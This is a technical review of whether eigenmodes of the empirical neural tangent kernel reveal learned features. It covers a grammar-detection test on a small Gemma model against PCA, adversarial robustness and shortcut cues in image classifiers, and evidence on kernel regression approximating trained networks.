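With 1,024 inputs, K̃ has 655,360 rows and would still take about 1,700 GB to store. Lin therefore still needs Lanczos iteration, but each vector now takes up 2.6 MB instead of about 1 GB. *Spectral Reach* (2026) uses a cruder reduction, computing the eNTK of a 3.8-million-parameter model for only 40 vocabulary entries on a single text sample. The resulting matrix is small enough to decompose in full, but it leaves out nearly all the outputs. Lin's reduction includes every output but finds only the leading modes.

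Each eigenvector of K̃ has 640 entries per input, but a feature needs only one number per input. Lin arranges the eigenvector as a 1,024 × 640 table, with one row per input, and computes its singular value decomposition. This writes the table as a sum of terms, each the product of a list of scores, one per input, and a direction in the residual stream. The largest term accounts for most of the table in the modes Lin computed, so Lin keeps only its scores. Because the map from K̃ to the full kernel preserves lengths and angles, the full eigenvector would give the same scores up to sign.

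### The grammar test

The inputs are 1,024 windows of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Lin draws 128 windows for each of eight parts of speech: adverbs, conjunctions, determiners, nouns, pronouns, proper nouns, punctuation and verbs. For each window, the actual next word and the model's predicted next word both belong to the intended part of speech, according to the language-processing toolkit Stanza.

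Stanza also labels finer properties of the predicted word, such as tense and number. Lin drops labels that fall short of 30 windows or 12 distinct words, and labels that nearly coincide with a part of speech or another label. This leaves six: plural, singular, third person, past tense, finite verb (a verb tied to a subject, such as "walks") and infinitive.

For each of the 18 layers, Lin computes the leading 25 modes of the kernel for only the MLP's output matrix, which writes directly to the residual stream. This gives 450 candidate modes for each grammatical feature. The baseline is activation PCA, which also uses 25 principal components of the residual stream at each layer.

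The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen window with the feature scores higher than a randomly chosen window without it. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. For example, if two windows with the feature get scores of 5 and 2, and two without it get 3 and 1, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.

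Lin splits the windows randomly into halves, picks the best mode and its sign for each feature on one half, and reports the AUROC on the other. The split matters because the best of 450 sets of random scores would reach an AUROC of about 0.62 for a part of speech on the half used for selection, but only about 0.5 on the other half. Lin computes both the modes and the principal components from all 1,024 windows before the split, so the test does not show that either also works on text that was not used to compute the kernel.

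### Results

The table gives the AUROC scores in the main run. The last column shows how often the eNTK scored best across the main run and three repeats with newly drawn windows. The third repeat had too few infinitives to include that label.

| Feature of the next word | Best eNTK mode | Best PCA direction | Difference | eNTK wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 | 0.049 | 4 of 4 |
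| Conjunction | 0.850 | 0.797 | 0.053 | 3 of 4 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 | 0.041 | 4 of 4 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.030 | 4 of 4 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 | 0.051 | 4 of 4 |
| Proper noun | 0.943 | 0.922 | 0.021 | 4 of 4 |
| Punctuation | 0.889 | 0.864 | 0.025 | 2 of 4 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 | 0.034 | 4 of 4 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 | 0.080 | 3 of 4 |
| Singular | 0.806 | 0.732 | 0.073 | 4 of 4 |
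| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 | −0.018 | 2 of 4 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 | 0.007 | 4 of 4 |
| Finite verb | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.008 | 4 of 4 |
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 | 0.016 | 3 of 3 |

The eNTK wins 13 of 14 comparisons in the main run and 49 of 55 overall. Its average lead is about 0.03. Its largest lead is 0.091, for infinitives in the first repeat, and its largest deficit is 0.024, for third person in the second repeat.

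Many of the individual margins are too small to mean much, including one eNTK win for punctuation by 0.0003. The test half contains about 64 windows for each part of speech, so an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03. Scoring both methods on the same windows should make the difference between them somewhat more precise, but the results also vary between draws, with the eNTK's score for third person ranging from 0.759 to 0.841.

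The eNTK outperforms the baseline on ten of the 14 features in every draw that includes them, and this consistency is more convincing than any single margin. The 55 comparisons are not independent, since the labels overlap (all infinitives are verbs, for example) and every draw uses the same model and the same collection of stories. Still, the results are so one-sided that the eNTK's lead over this particular baseline is probably not due to chance.

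When AUROC is close to 1, a small difference in it can also mean a large relative difference in errors. For nouns, PCA puts 3.6% of pairs in the wrong order and the eNTK 0.6%. The near-perfect score for infinitives is less reliable because the test half may contain only a few dozen of them or fewer. The label fell below the 30-window threshold in one repeat, so it is probably not much more common in the others.

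The best modes all come from the later layers, 11 to 17. This makes sense for labels that describe the next word, since later layers are closer to the prediction.

### What three of the modes respond to

Lin also lists the 20 highest-scoring windows for three modes, which gives some idea of how one might interpret a mode without labels.

For a mode in layer 16, all 20 windows continue with a verb in its base form. Fifteen end in "to", as in "Lily started to", and the other five end in "didn't", "didn't even" or "can". Since a detector for the word "to" would not explain those five, the mode seems to respond to the kind of verb that comes next and not only to the last word.

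In all 20 windows for a mode in layer 15, the next word is a past-tense verb. Thirteen windows end in "he" or "she", and the others end in words such as "quickly", "never" and "and". Again, the last words are too varied for the mode to be detecting only one or two words.

Another mode in the same layer scores highest on windows followed by a noun. In the top 20 windows, the next word is a common noun 19 times and a proper noun once ("Girl", in the name Little Girl). Most of the windows end in "the" or "her". But in 18 of the 20, the next word has already appeared in the window. For example, one window contains "Let me wipe your tears" and ends in "wiped the bunny's", and the next word is "tears". The mode might therefore respond partly to an opportunity to repeat a noun, but the pattern could also be a coincidence because TinyStories often repeats nouns. The AUROC for nouns can't distinguish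 these explanations, but comparing the mode's scores on new and repeated nouns would.

The part-of-speech labels are similarly ambiguous. Lin's requirement of 12 distinct words applies to the finer labels but not to the parts of speech, and some parts of speech contain very few common words. Most conjunctions in a children's story are "and" or "but", so a mode that predicts "and" would score well as a conjunction detector without representing conjunctions in general.

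### Controls that could explain the lead

The kernel and the PCA baseline differ in the activations they start from as well as in their use of gradients. The kernel of an MLP's output matrix contains the inner products of the MLP's hidden activations, as in the addition Transformer. Lin's baseline uses the residual stream, which sums the contributions of all layers up to that point.

In the last block, the kernel's other factor comes from the derivative of r(x) with respect to the matrix's output. If this derivative were the same for all inputs, the modes would again give the uncentred PCA scores of the hidden activations, each paired with one direction in the residual stream. If the derivative varied little, a single product should account for most of each mode, as Lin observed.

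The derivative varies in Gemma because the model normalises the residual stream before the unembedding. It varies more in earlier layers because later blocks process their output and can also carry information from earlier positions to the last one. Lin does not report how much this variation matters, but applying PCA to the hidden activations of the same MLPs would show it directly. If PCA matched the eNTK on those activations, the eNTK's lead in the table would come from the choice of activations, not from the gradients.

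The labels may also favour the eNTK because they describe the predicted next word, so the model's output nearly determines them. A dictionary alone could give the right part of speech for most predicted words. The kernel consists of derivatives of the output, whereas ordinary PCA ranks directions by variance, whether or not the model uses them for its prediction.

For example, suppose the residual stream has variance 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and the unembedding multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 2. PCA ranks the first direction higher, but the second contributes more variance to the output (4 versus 0.09).

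A fairer baseline would apply PCA to U r(x), or equivalently to (UᵀU)^½ r(x), which has only 640 entries. This gives PCA the same weighting by the unembedding that S gives the kernel. At an intermediate layer, the weights should also include the effect of the later layers. The Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues in 2026, provides a suitable matrix. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes building it by averaging the Jacobian from an intermediate residual stream to the final one over prompts and positions, then multiplying the average by the unembedding matrix.

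In a related method, *Shaped SAEs* (2026) computes the singular value decomposition of the averaged Jacobian and projects the activations onto the directions that most strongly affect the final residual stream. For layer 12 of the larger model Gemma-2-2B, it compares versions that keep between 768 and 1,792 directions. Running PCA after such a projection would be a control for Lin's test that takes little compute. If PCA then performed as well as the eNTK, sensitivity to the output would explain the eNTK's advantage, and researchers could get that sensitivity without computing a kernel.

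### Balanced data and known labels

Lin balanced the windows by the same parts of speech that the eigenmodes then recover. Eigenmodes depend on the dataset, so this balancing makes the parts of speech easier to find.

In a simplified kernel, two windows have similarity s if they share a part of speech and a smaller similarity t if they don't. With 128 windows in each of eight groups, seven modes distinguish the groups, all with eigenvalue 128(s − t). If one part of speech had only 10 windows, the eigenvalue of the mode that separates it from the others would fall to about 10(s − t) or slightly more, and the mode could drop out of the leading 25. Using equal group sizes helps PCA in the same way, so it doesn't explain why the eNTK outperforms PCA. But results from a balanced sample don't show whether either method would find the rarer parts of speech in ordinary text.

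Because the seven modes are tied, a single mode also need not match a single part of speech. A similar effect may contribute to the lower scores for determiners and pronouns in Gemma. Measuring the subspace overlap between the leading modes and all eight parts of speech would show whether the kernel contains these features in mixed form. Lin used this measure for the addition networks but reports only single-mode scores for Gemma.

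A more basic limitation is that the test uses labels to choose the modes. It shows that each of 14 known features has a reasonably good match among the 450 modes. An analyst looking for unknown features would have no labels and would have to interpret each mode from its highest-scoring windows. The three examples suggest that this is possible for some modes, but they don't show how many of the rest have a clear meaning or how many are near-copies of modes in neighbouring layers.

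Lin considers it an advantage that the method works with so little data. The 65,536 tokens in the windows are probably too few to train a sparse autoencoder, which is why PCA is the only baseline. A method that needs little data would be useful for studying rare situations, but researchers would first need a way to tell meaningful modes from the others without labels.

### Larger models and causal tests

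As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the Gemma test or extended it to a larger model. Later work that cites Lin has mostly taken up other parts of the paper. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) cite Lin's results on modular addition and find that Fourier structure also continues to emerge in the kernel of their own networks after training accuracy has saturated. They attribute this to weight decay, which leaves some error on the training data that keeps changing the kernel.

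Computation should not be the main obstacle to a larger test. In *The Global Empirical NTK*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of matrix-vector products on three pretrained Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Their kernel describes changes in the hidden states of all blocks instead of the output. They show it factors, with a relative error below 10⁻⁴, into one part for the direct effects of the parameters and another for how those effects spread through the network. They do not compare its eigenmodes with features of the text, but they have released their code as a library.

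The evidence from Gemma is also only correlational, as Lin says. A mode whose score tracks nouns need not be part of how the model predicts nouns. To find out, researchers would have to change something in the model that corresponds to the mode and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

Moving the parameters along an eigenmode's direction in parameter space changes the model's outputs in proportion to the mode's eigenvector v. If v has large entries on windows that precede a noun, the model's scores on those windows will change, even if the mode has no meaning beyond the dataset. This intervention is therefore weak evidence that the mode is a general feature. A more useful experiment would test the modified model on new text to see whether noun prediction changes in general while other predictions stay the same. It would also need comparisons with parameter changes of the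 same size in random directions and in directions derived from PCA.

The closest published experiment uses gradients of the training loss instead of gradients of the outputs. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) fine-tuned the larger model Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instruction-response pairs and computed a gradient for each pair. Rosser corrected the gradients for differences in curvature, then used sparse dictionary learning, which needed no labels, to express each gradient as a combination of a few atoms from a set of 500. The atoms whose examples had the most similar gradients corresponded to tasks such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic.

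Each atom is also a direction in which to change the weights. Rosser tested five of them on 100 prompts each. Moving the weights along one atom raised the share of responses with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way lowered it to 0%. Moving along two others raised the frequency of the associated behaviours by 12 and 16 percentage points, and the remaining two produced increases of 5 points or less. The increases are better evidence than the decreases, because a large enough change to the weights can suppress a behaviour by damaging the model. The strongest changes along the atom for yes-or-no answers made the model incoherent.

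The atom for bulleted lists had the largest effect, although the gradients of its examples had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10. The average for the yes-or-no atom was 0.65, but that atom raised the frequency of yes-or-no answers by only 12 points. How cleanly a direction grouped the data was therefore a poor guide to how much it changed the model's behaviour. The same could be true of eigenmodes, in which case a high AUROC would not identify the modes most useful for intervention.

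Researchers can also learn a direction for a feature they have already chosen. *The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) presents software that learns a feature direction by comparing a language model's gradients on factual and counterfactual text, then uses that direction to rewrite the model's weights. Its examples include grammatical features. Such a direction would be a demanding comparison for an eNTK mode that matches the same feature, since both could be tested by their effect on the model's predictions.

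## Image classifiers: robust cues and shortcuts

Three years before Lin's paper, researchers were already treating kernel eigenvectors as features of image classifiers. Nobody has a full list of ground-truth features for photographs, so the researchers either disturbed the images slightly and checked which eigenmodes still predicted the right class, or trained networks on data with a known misleading cue and checked which eigenmodes responded to it. Some of their results concern the infinite-width kernel, which does not depend on training, and others concern the kernel of a trained network.

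### One term for each eigenvector

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, took the mode-by-mode formula for kernel regression and treated each eigenvector's term as a feature:

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = K(x, X)vᵢ ⟨vᵢ, Y⟩ / λᵢ

Here Y contains the training labels. Each term is Lin's score F(x) multiplied by the constant ⟨vᵢ, Y⟩/λᵢ. In a two-class task, the score and the term therefore rank the images in the same order, or in reverse order if the constant is negative, but the term also gives the direction and size of the mode's effect on the prediction.

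With more than two classes, ⟨vᵢ, Y⟩ is a list with one number per class, and each term multiplies that list by the image's score. A term can therefore favour only two classes, the one with the largest number when the score is positive and the one with the smallest when it is negative. On ten equally common digits, a single term can classify at most about 20% of images correctly.

Tsilivis and Kempe call a term useful if it predicts the class more accurately than always guessing the most common class. Its robustness is its accuracy when an adversary can change every image slightly to make the term fail. They tested the first 100 terms on handwritten digits from MNIST and on photographs of cars and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, using infinite-width kernels of fully connected and convolutional networks.

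The terms with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many others were useful but not robust, and their gradients with respect to the pixels looked like noise. For one photograph of a car, the fourth term seemed to respond to the dominant colour and the fifth to horizontal edges. The first five terms looked similar across seven architectures. These kernels are fixed before training, so the similarity points to structure in the photographs rather than anything a network learned.

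Discarding the fragile terms did not produce a good robust classifier. Keeping only the most robust terms gave some robustness on cars and aeroplanes, but on the ten digits Tsilivis and Kempe found no selection of terms that was both reasonably accurate and robust.

### Why a large eigenvalue makes a mode stable

In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) prove that a small change to the input changes f⁽ⁱ⁾ by at most an amount of order 1/λᵢ. This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that modes with small eigenvalues are fragile.

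A linear model shows more directly what happens. Every mode corresponds to a unit direction uᵢ in input space, and

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (x · uᵢ) ⟨vᵢ, Y⟩ / √λᵢ

An adversary has to move x by at least |x · uᵢ| to flip the sign of this term. Over N training inputs, the root mean square of x · uᵢ is √(λᵢ/N). If λᵢ/N is 4, the typical distance to a sign flip is 2, and a change of length 0.5 rarely flips the sign. If λᵢ/N is 0.01, the typical distance is 0.1, and the same change flips most signs.

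The labels do not affect this distance, so a large eigenvalue makes a mode stable but not necessarily informative about the class. Singh and colleagues similarly conclude that linear models on fixed features learn the high-eigenvalue directions first, but that these directions are robust predictors only if they align with the true signal.

They also apply the idea to trained networks. For each class, they keep the directions in the last hidden layer with the largest λ(β · u)², where β is the class's output weights and u is an eigenvector of the uncentred covariance of the activations, with eigenvalue λ. These directions correspond to the eigenmodes of the last layer's kernel. The score is the direction's mean squared contribution to the class output, so it depends on the output weights as well as the direction's variance.

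For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network) on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 43.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 83.2%. For a normally trained ResNet-18, accuracy under attack rose from 1.0% to 4.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 95.3% to 88.5%. The leading modes of a trained network therefore contain a little extra robustness.

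### Kernels of trained networks

Adversarial training uses images altered at each step to fool the current network. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the eNTK of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 during ordinary and adversarial training. Under adversarial training, the kernel stopped rotating much earlier and stayed much smaller, and its top 20 modes accounted for a larger share of the summed squared eigenvalues.

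They conclude that the network learns to depend more on its most robust features. Their measurements don't fully support this, because they tested the robustness of single modes only for infinite-width kernels. A larger eigenvalue also does not mean a larger contribution to the output, since the eigenvalue cancels on the training inputs.

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They found a higher effective rank after adversarial training, meaning the eigenvalues were spread over more modes. This result and the larger share of the top 20 can both be true, because the share is computed from squared eigenvalues. A long tail of small eigenvalues barely affects that share but raises the effective rank. The two studies also used different networks and images.

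Loo and colleagues then tested the kernels alone, leaving out the network's own output. They froze the network's parameter gradients at one point in training and fitted a linear model on them with unaltered images. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range.

| Frozen kernel | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| At initialisation | 34.1% | 0.0% |
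| After ordinary training | 85.1% | 41.4% |
| After adversarial training | 79.7% | 55.5% |

Most of what the linear model needs is thus missing from the initial kernel and appears during training. This supports Lin's choice to use the final kernel.

But the results also count against Lin's eNTK hypothesis, that regression with the final kernel approximates the trained network. The normally trained network had almost no accuracy under attack, whereas a linear model on its final kernel reached 41%. Attacks designed for the linear model also transferred poorly to the network. Loo and colleagues suggest that the less robust kernels of early training still contribute heavily to the network's output. The comparison is weakened because the 41% varied by about 10 points between runs and the attack may be less effective against linearised models. Still, a model with similar eigenmodes can apparently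 behave very differently from the network outside the training data.

The kernel does eventually settle. In Loo and colleagues' experiments, it was close to its final form within about 30 epochs. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and found that the kernel hardly changed from one epoch to the next from epoch 10 until epoch 100, when they lowered the learning rate. Lazy-regime theory may describe such a period well, and would then explain what the network learns during it, but not what it had learned before.

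The same split appears with adversarial examples. Tsilivis and Kempe found that attacks computed from the infinite-width kernel fooled wide two-layer networks trained in the lazy regime as effectively as attacks computed from the networks themselves. Attacks computed from ResNet-18's initial kernel did not transfer to the trained network at all.

Loo and colleagues also tried to visualize the top four eigenmodes. They searched for images whose parameter gradient for the "dog" output pointed as closely as possible along, or against, a mode's direction in parameter space. For the initial kernel, the images looked like noise. After ordinary training, they showed some edges but remained largely uninterpretable. They clearly resembled classes only after adversarial training.

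This suggests that optimising an input, as Lin did for modular addition, may not work well for interpreting the modes of ordinary classifiers. The modes may still be meaningful, because an optimiser can reach a high score through tiny pixel patterns that never occur in photographs. Listing the real images with the highest scores, as Lin did with text for Gemma, would avoid this problem.

### How common cues get large eigenvalues

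Stable modes can still be misleading if they capture shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as water behind a waterbird. Lim and colleagues ask which features have large eigenvalues when shortcuts are common in the data.

Their result for a linear network on Gaussian clusters gives the eigenvalues exactly. Let cluster k have centre μₖ and weight πₖ (its share of the inputs), and write s for the average variance within clusters. If the centres are orthogonal, the projection onto centre k has eigenvalue

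λₖ = s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²

Suppose there are two clusters with centres of length 1, weights 0.9 and 0.1, and s = 0.1. The label is 1 in the large cluster and −1 in the small one. The eigenvalues are 1.0 and 0.2, so the network learns the common cue five times as fast as the rare one.

The common cue also keeps an advantage after training. Increasing the weight wₖ on a direction reduces the error only for inputs in that cluster, but it also amplifies the random scatter of every input. The average squared error is therefore the sum of πₖ(1 − |wₖ|)² + s wₖ² over the clusters, which is smallest at

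|wₖ| = πₖ / (πₖ + s)

This gives 0.9 for the common cue and 0.5 for the rare one. An input that contains both cues at equal strength gets an output of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the output follows the common cue. If the variance is zero, both weights are 1. The eigenvalues are then 0.9 and 0.1, so the network still learns the cues at different speeds but ends up using them equally.

The advantage comes from the cue's frequency, not from the eigenvalue itself. Lim and colleagues note that longer centres raise the eigenvalue but can lower the weight. If the large cluster's centre had length 3, its eigenvalue would rise to 8.2, but its weight would fall to 0.33, below that of the rare cue.

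### Cues that occur together

In a dataset with shortcuts, the misleading cue and the genuine one usually occur together, so the eigenmodes mix them. This happens in a simplified version of the waterbird problem, where each image has two coordinates, ±2 for the background and ±1 for the bird, plus random noise. The label is the type of bird, and the background agrees with it in 95% of images.

The leading eigenfunction points along (0.91, 0.42), so it depends mostly on the background but also partly on the bird. The other eigenfunction points along (−0.42, 0.91). These directions do not depend on the amount of scatter. The table splits the trained linear network's output into one term per mode for an image whose background indicates 1 and whose bird indicates −1.

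| | Variance 0.1 | Variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 4.94 and 0.26 | 5.84 and 1.16 |
| Term of the leading mode | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Term of the weaker mode | −0.97 | −0.22 |
| Total output | −0.39 | 0.27 |
| The network follows | the bird | the background |

With little scatter, the weaker mode outweighs the leading one and the network classifies the bird correctly, but with more scatter the network follows the background. The leading eigenmode is the same in both cases, so it can't show which cue the network will follow when the two conflict. Singh and colleagues' score doesn't show this either, because the leading mode supplies over 90% of the mean squared output in both cases. An analyst would have to test the network on images in which the cues conflict.

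### Saliency maps and measurements

Lim and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in nonlinear networks. For a small convolutional network, they computed a saliency map for each eigenvector's term, highlighting the pixels to which that term is most sensitive. Their formula uses the fixed kernel from lazy-regime theory.

In Patched-MNIST, the network has to distinguish digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a small patch marks 95% of the low digits but only 5% of the high ones. Maps of the modes with large eigenvalues highlighted the patch. They highlighted the background in Waterbirds, and the edges of the face or the background in CelebA, where the task is to recognise blonde hair. These maps agree with the theory, but they cover only a few example images, and a fixed kernel cannot show what the network learned.

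For trained networks, Lim and colleagues measured two properties of a candidate label g, which assigns 1 or −1 to every image. They define predictability as the average product of g and the true label. Availability measures how well g aligns with the leading modes of the current eNTK:

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖) = Σᵢ (λᵢ / ‖K‖) cos²(vᵢ, g)

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the summed squared eigenvalues.

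The shortcut labels were chosen by looking at the trained networks' predictions. For Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet classified only 47% of waterbirds on land correctly, so the shortcut label is the true label with all waterbirds on land changed to landbirds. For CelebA, the shortcut label similarly counts blonde men as not blonde.

The reported predictabilities are 0.987 for Waterbirds and 0.991 for CelebA. These appear to be the shares of images on which the two labels agree. If so, the predictabilities under the definition would be 0.974 and 0.982. Either way, the shortcut labels are nearly identical to the true labels. The networks' test predictions matched the shortcut labels only slightly more often than the true labels, at about 83% against 82% for Waterbirds and 95.3% against 95.1% for CelebA.

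The next table shows how much higher the shortcut label's availability was than the true label's after 1,000 training steps, over five runs. The kernel covers 500 training images.

| Dataset | Network | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.018 ± 0.008 |
| CelebA | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.026 ± 0.009 |
| Colored-MNIST | Two-layer | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.004 |
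| Patched-MNIST | Two-layer | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.005 |

The differences all have the predicted sign, but those for the photographs are small and have another possible explanation. About 78% of the Waterbirds training images show landbirds, and the shortcut label puts a few more images in that majority. The shortcut label is therefore closer to the constant vector, with a squared cosine of about 0.34 compared with 0.31 for the true label. If the kernel has a dominant, nearly constant mode, as Jacot and colleagues found on handwritten digits, this gap alone could produce a difference of up to 0.03.

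Another experiment by Lim and colleagues suggests that the problem is real. They shrank the birds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 without pretraining. Its predictions followed the background more than the bird, yet the background label had lower availability than the true label. They attribute this to the network first learning to classify every image as a landbird, which favours labels that are close to constant.

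The result for Colored-MNIST, where the shortcut label is the digit's colour, is more convincing because both colours are about equally common and the difference is much larger. In Patched-MNIST, availability also rose as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

### Looking for shortcuts with eigenmodes

A large eigenvalue can thus correspond to a cue that is common, strong and stable under small changes but wrong outside the training data, so the leading eigenmodes are a reasonable place to look for shortcuts. An analyst could inspect the images that score highest on each one and check whether they share a background, colour or watermark instead of the intended object.

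Using the same ranking to decide which features a network should rely on would be unsafe. Someone who kept only the top modes to make a classifier more robust might keep those that respond to the water and discard those that respond to the bird. The ranking can also omit features the network does use, since Lim and colleagues found a background shortcut that availability did not detect.

The linear theory also leaves out the effect of earlier training, because a linear network's kernel would be the same with or without it. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish cats from dogs on data in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. Without pretraining, the colour-based shortcut label had the higher availability, and the network relied on it. With pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true label had the higher availability, and the network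 relied more on that.

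## Small Llama models: learning moves to weaker eigenmodes

Researchers who look for features in the kernel usually examine only the eigenmodes with the largest eigenvalues, such as the leading 25 per layer that Lin computed for Gemma-3-270M. They can find most of what a network has learned only if it is in those modes.

Lin's argument that they do has two premises. The first is the eNTK hypothesis, that regression with the trained kernel approximates the network. The second is that the kernel's spectrum is steep, which is supposed to make it safe to drop the weak modes.

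### Does the trained kernel reproduce the network?

Lin cites four earlier papers as evidence for the eNTK hypothesis, and they support it to different degrees. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a 20-layer image network normally for some number of epochs, then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point and continued training. When they switched after 3 or 4 epochs, the linear model's error was at most a third of the error with the initial kernel. When they switched after 30 to 90 epochs, the linear model essentially matched a network trained for the full 200.

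This set-up favours the kernel because the linear model starts from the network's current outputs and only has to correct the remaining errors, whereas Lin's formula has to build the whole function from zero. Fort and colleagues also stopped the linear training when test error was lowest.

In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) labelled photographs by the sign of the 400th eigenfunction of a ResNet-18's initial kernel, a task poorly suited to networks. A linear model with the trained kernel learned these labels faster than one with the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower and close to the network's. The trained kernel therefore described the network better than the initial kernel did, as the eNTK hypothesis predicts.

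Their other measurements are less encouraging for finding features. When they trained a network on the 500th eigenfunction, the kernel's alignment with that function grew far more than with the other eigenfunctions they compared. If training mostly increases alignment with the target itself, the kernel's leading eigenfunctions may describe the labels well without containing the intermediate properties, such as wheels or snouts, that the network uses to predict them.

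According to *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021), the hypothesis should hold if the kernel's eigenvectors and the ratios of its eigenvalues settle before the loss falls much, and the kernel then grows only by a common factor c. A step with kernel cK and learning rate η has the same effect as a step with kernel K and learning rate cη, so this growth changes the speed of learning but not the result. The trained network is then equivalent to kernel regression with its final kernel. The paper found this behaviour in networks with small initial weights and whitened data, meaning inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The effect can be weaker when data are not whitened, as is the case for nearly all text and photographs.

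The fourth paper, *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022), is mainly about computation. It proves that a much smaller kernel, computed from the sum of a network's outputs, converges to the true eNTK at initialisation, but the theorem does not cover trained networks. For a network with ten outputs, the smaller kernel needs a hundredth of the memory.

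A more direct test comes from physics. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) trained a network to predict the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting from its chemical composition alone. They then fitted the same temperatures by kernel regression. The table gives the errors in kelvins.

| Method | Mean error | Root mean square error |
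|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 | 7.20 |
| Regression with the trained kernel | 2.24 | 7.61 |
| Regression with the untrained kernel | 21.7 | 31.9 |

The trained kernel comes within about 6% of the network on both measures, which is good evidence for the hypothesis in this case. Comparing their predictions for each material would give stronger evidence, because two models can have the same average error and still disagree about individual materials.

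The untrained kernel is a suspiciously weak baseline, because always predicting zero would give a smaller mean error. The network's predictions average 17.5 K with a mean error of 2.11 K, so the true average is at most about 19.6 K. Poor scaling or regularisation could explain part of the kernel's large error, so the tenfold gap probably overstates how much of the useful structure came from training.

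Kaplan and colleagues tested a formula for regression onto fixed targets, using a network with one output. Language models have thousands of outputs and train on cross-entropy loss. For a token that always follows a given text, this loss keeps falling as the token's score rises, so there is no finite target y to put into the formula. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) notes that the standard result that the kernel converges to a fixed one in wide networks also relies on squared error loss.

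Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) report another negative result, for a different kernel, in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. They found that adding a layer to a network and making the corresponding change to its theoretical kernel did not have matching effects on prediction errors. This counts against the lazy-regime theory as a description of practical networks, but not directly against regression with a trained kernel.

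The hypothesis has support for some networks trained on squared error, but it remains an open question for language models. Similar accuracy on ordinary inputs is not enough to confirm it, because the image classifiers of Loo and colleagues behaved very differently from their kernels under adversarial attack.

### Weak modes can carry much of the output

The second premise, that the spectrum is steep, holds well in the superconductor network. Kaplan and colleagues found fewer than ten eigenvalues between 10⁶ and 10⁹, and the rest below that range. After they subtracted the mean, two directions accounted for 92% of the kernel's variance and three for 95.3%.

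But modes that hold 92% of the kernel's variance need not produce 92% of the predictions, because the eigenvalues cancel on the training inputs. Suppose a kernel has eigenvalues 9 and 1 and the target has equal components along the two modes. Dropping the weak mode removes 10% of the sum of the eigenvalues but half of the squared output, and it would remove half for any two positive eigenvalues.

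The superconductor data contain a hint of this problem. The materials closest to a copper-oxide superconductor in the kernel's geometry still had transition temperatures that varied by about 20 K in either direction. Any distinction the regression makes between these neighbours has to come from directions that add little to the distance between them, and these directions mostly have small eigenvalues.

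Regularisation can make truncation safer. Kaplan and colleagues used ridge regression, which adds a constant ρ to every eigenvalue before inverting the kernel. A mode with eigenvalue λ then contributes only λ/(λ + ρ) of its share of the target. With ρ = 1, the modes in the example contribute 90% and 50% of their shares, and a mode with eigenvalue 0.01 contributes about 1%. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because t steps fit only 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of each mode. An analyst can therefore discard modes that training never reached, so the number of modes to keep depends on how far down the spectrum training gets.

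### Spectral position

In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues introduce a measure of this for networks too large for an eigendecomposition. Let g be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every output on every input. For squared error, g is the residual. The parameter gradient is Jᵀg, and a gradient descent step with learning rate η lowers the loss, to first order, by η times

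‖Jᵀg‖² = gᵀKg = Σₖ λₖ (vₖ · g)²

Each mode's contribution is its eigenvalue times the squared component of g along it. Dividing by the squared length of g and by the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the trace of K, gives the spectral position:

χ = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² tr K) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

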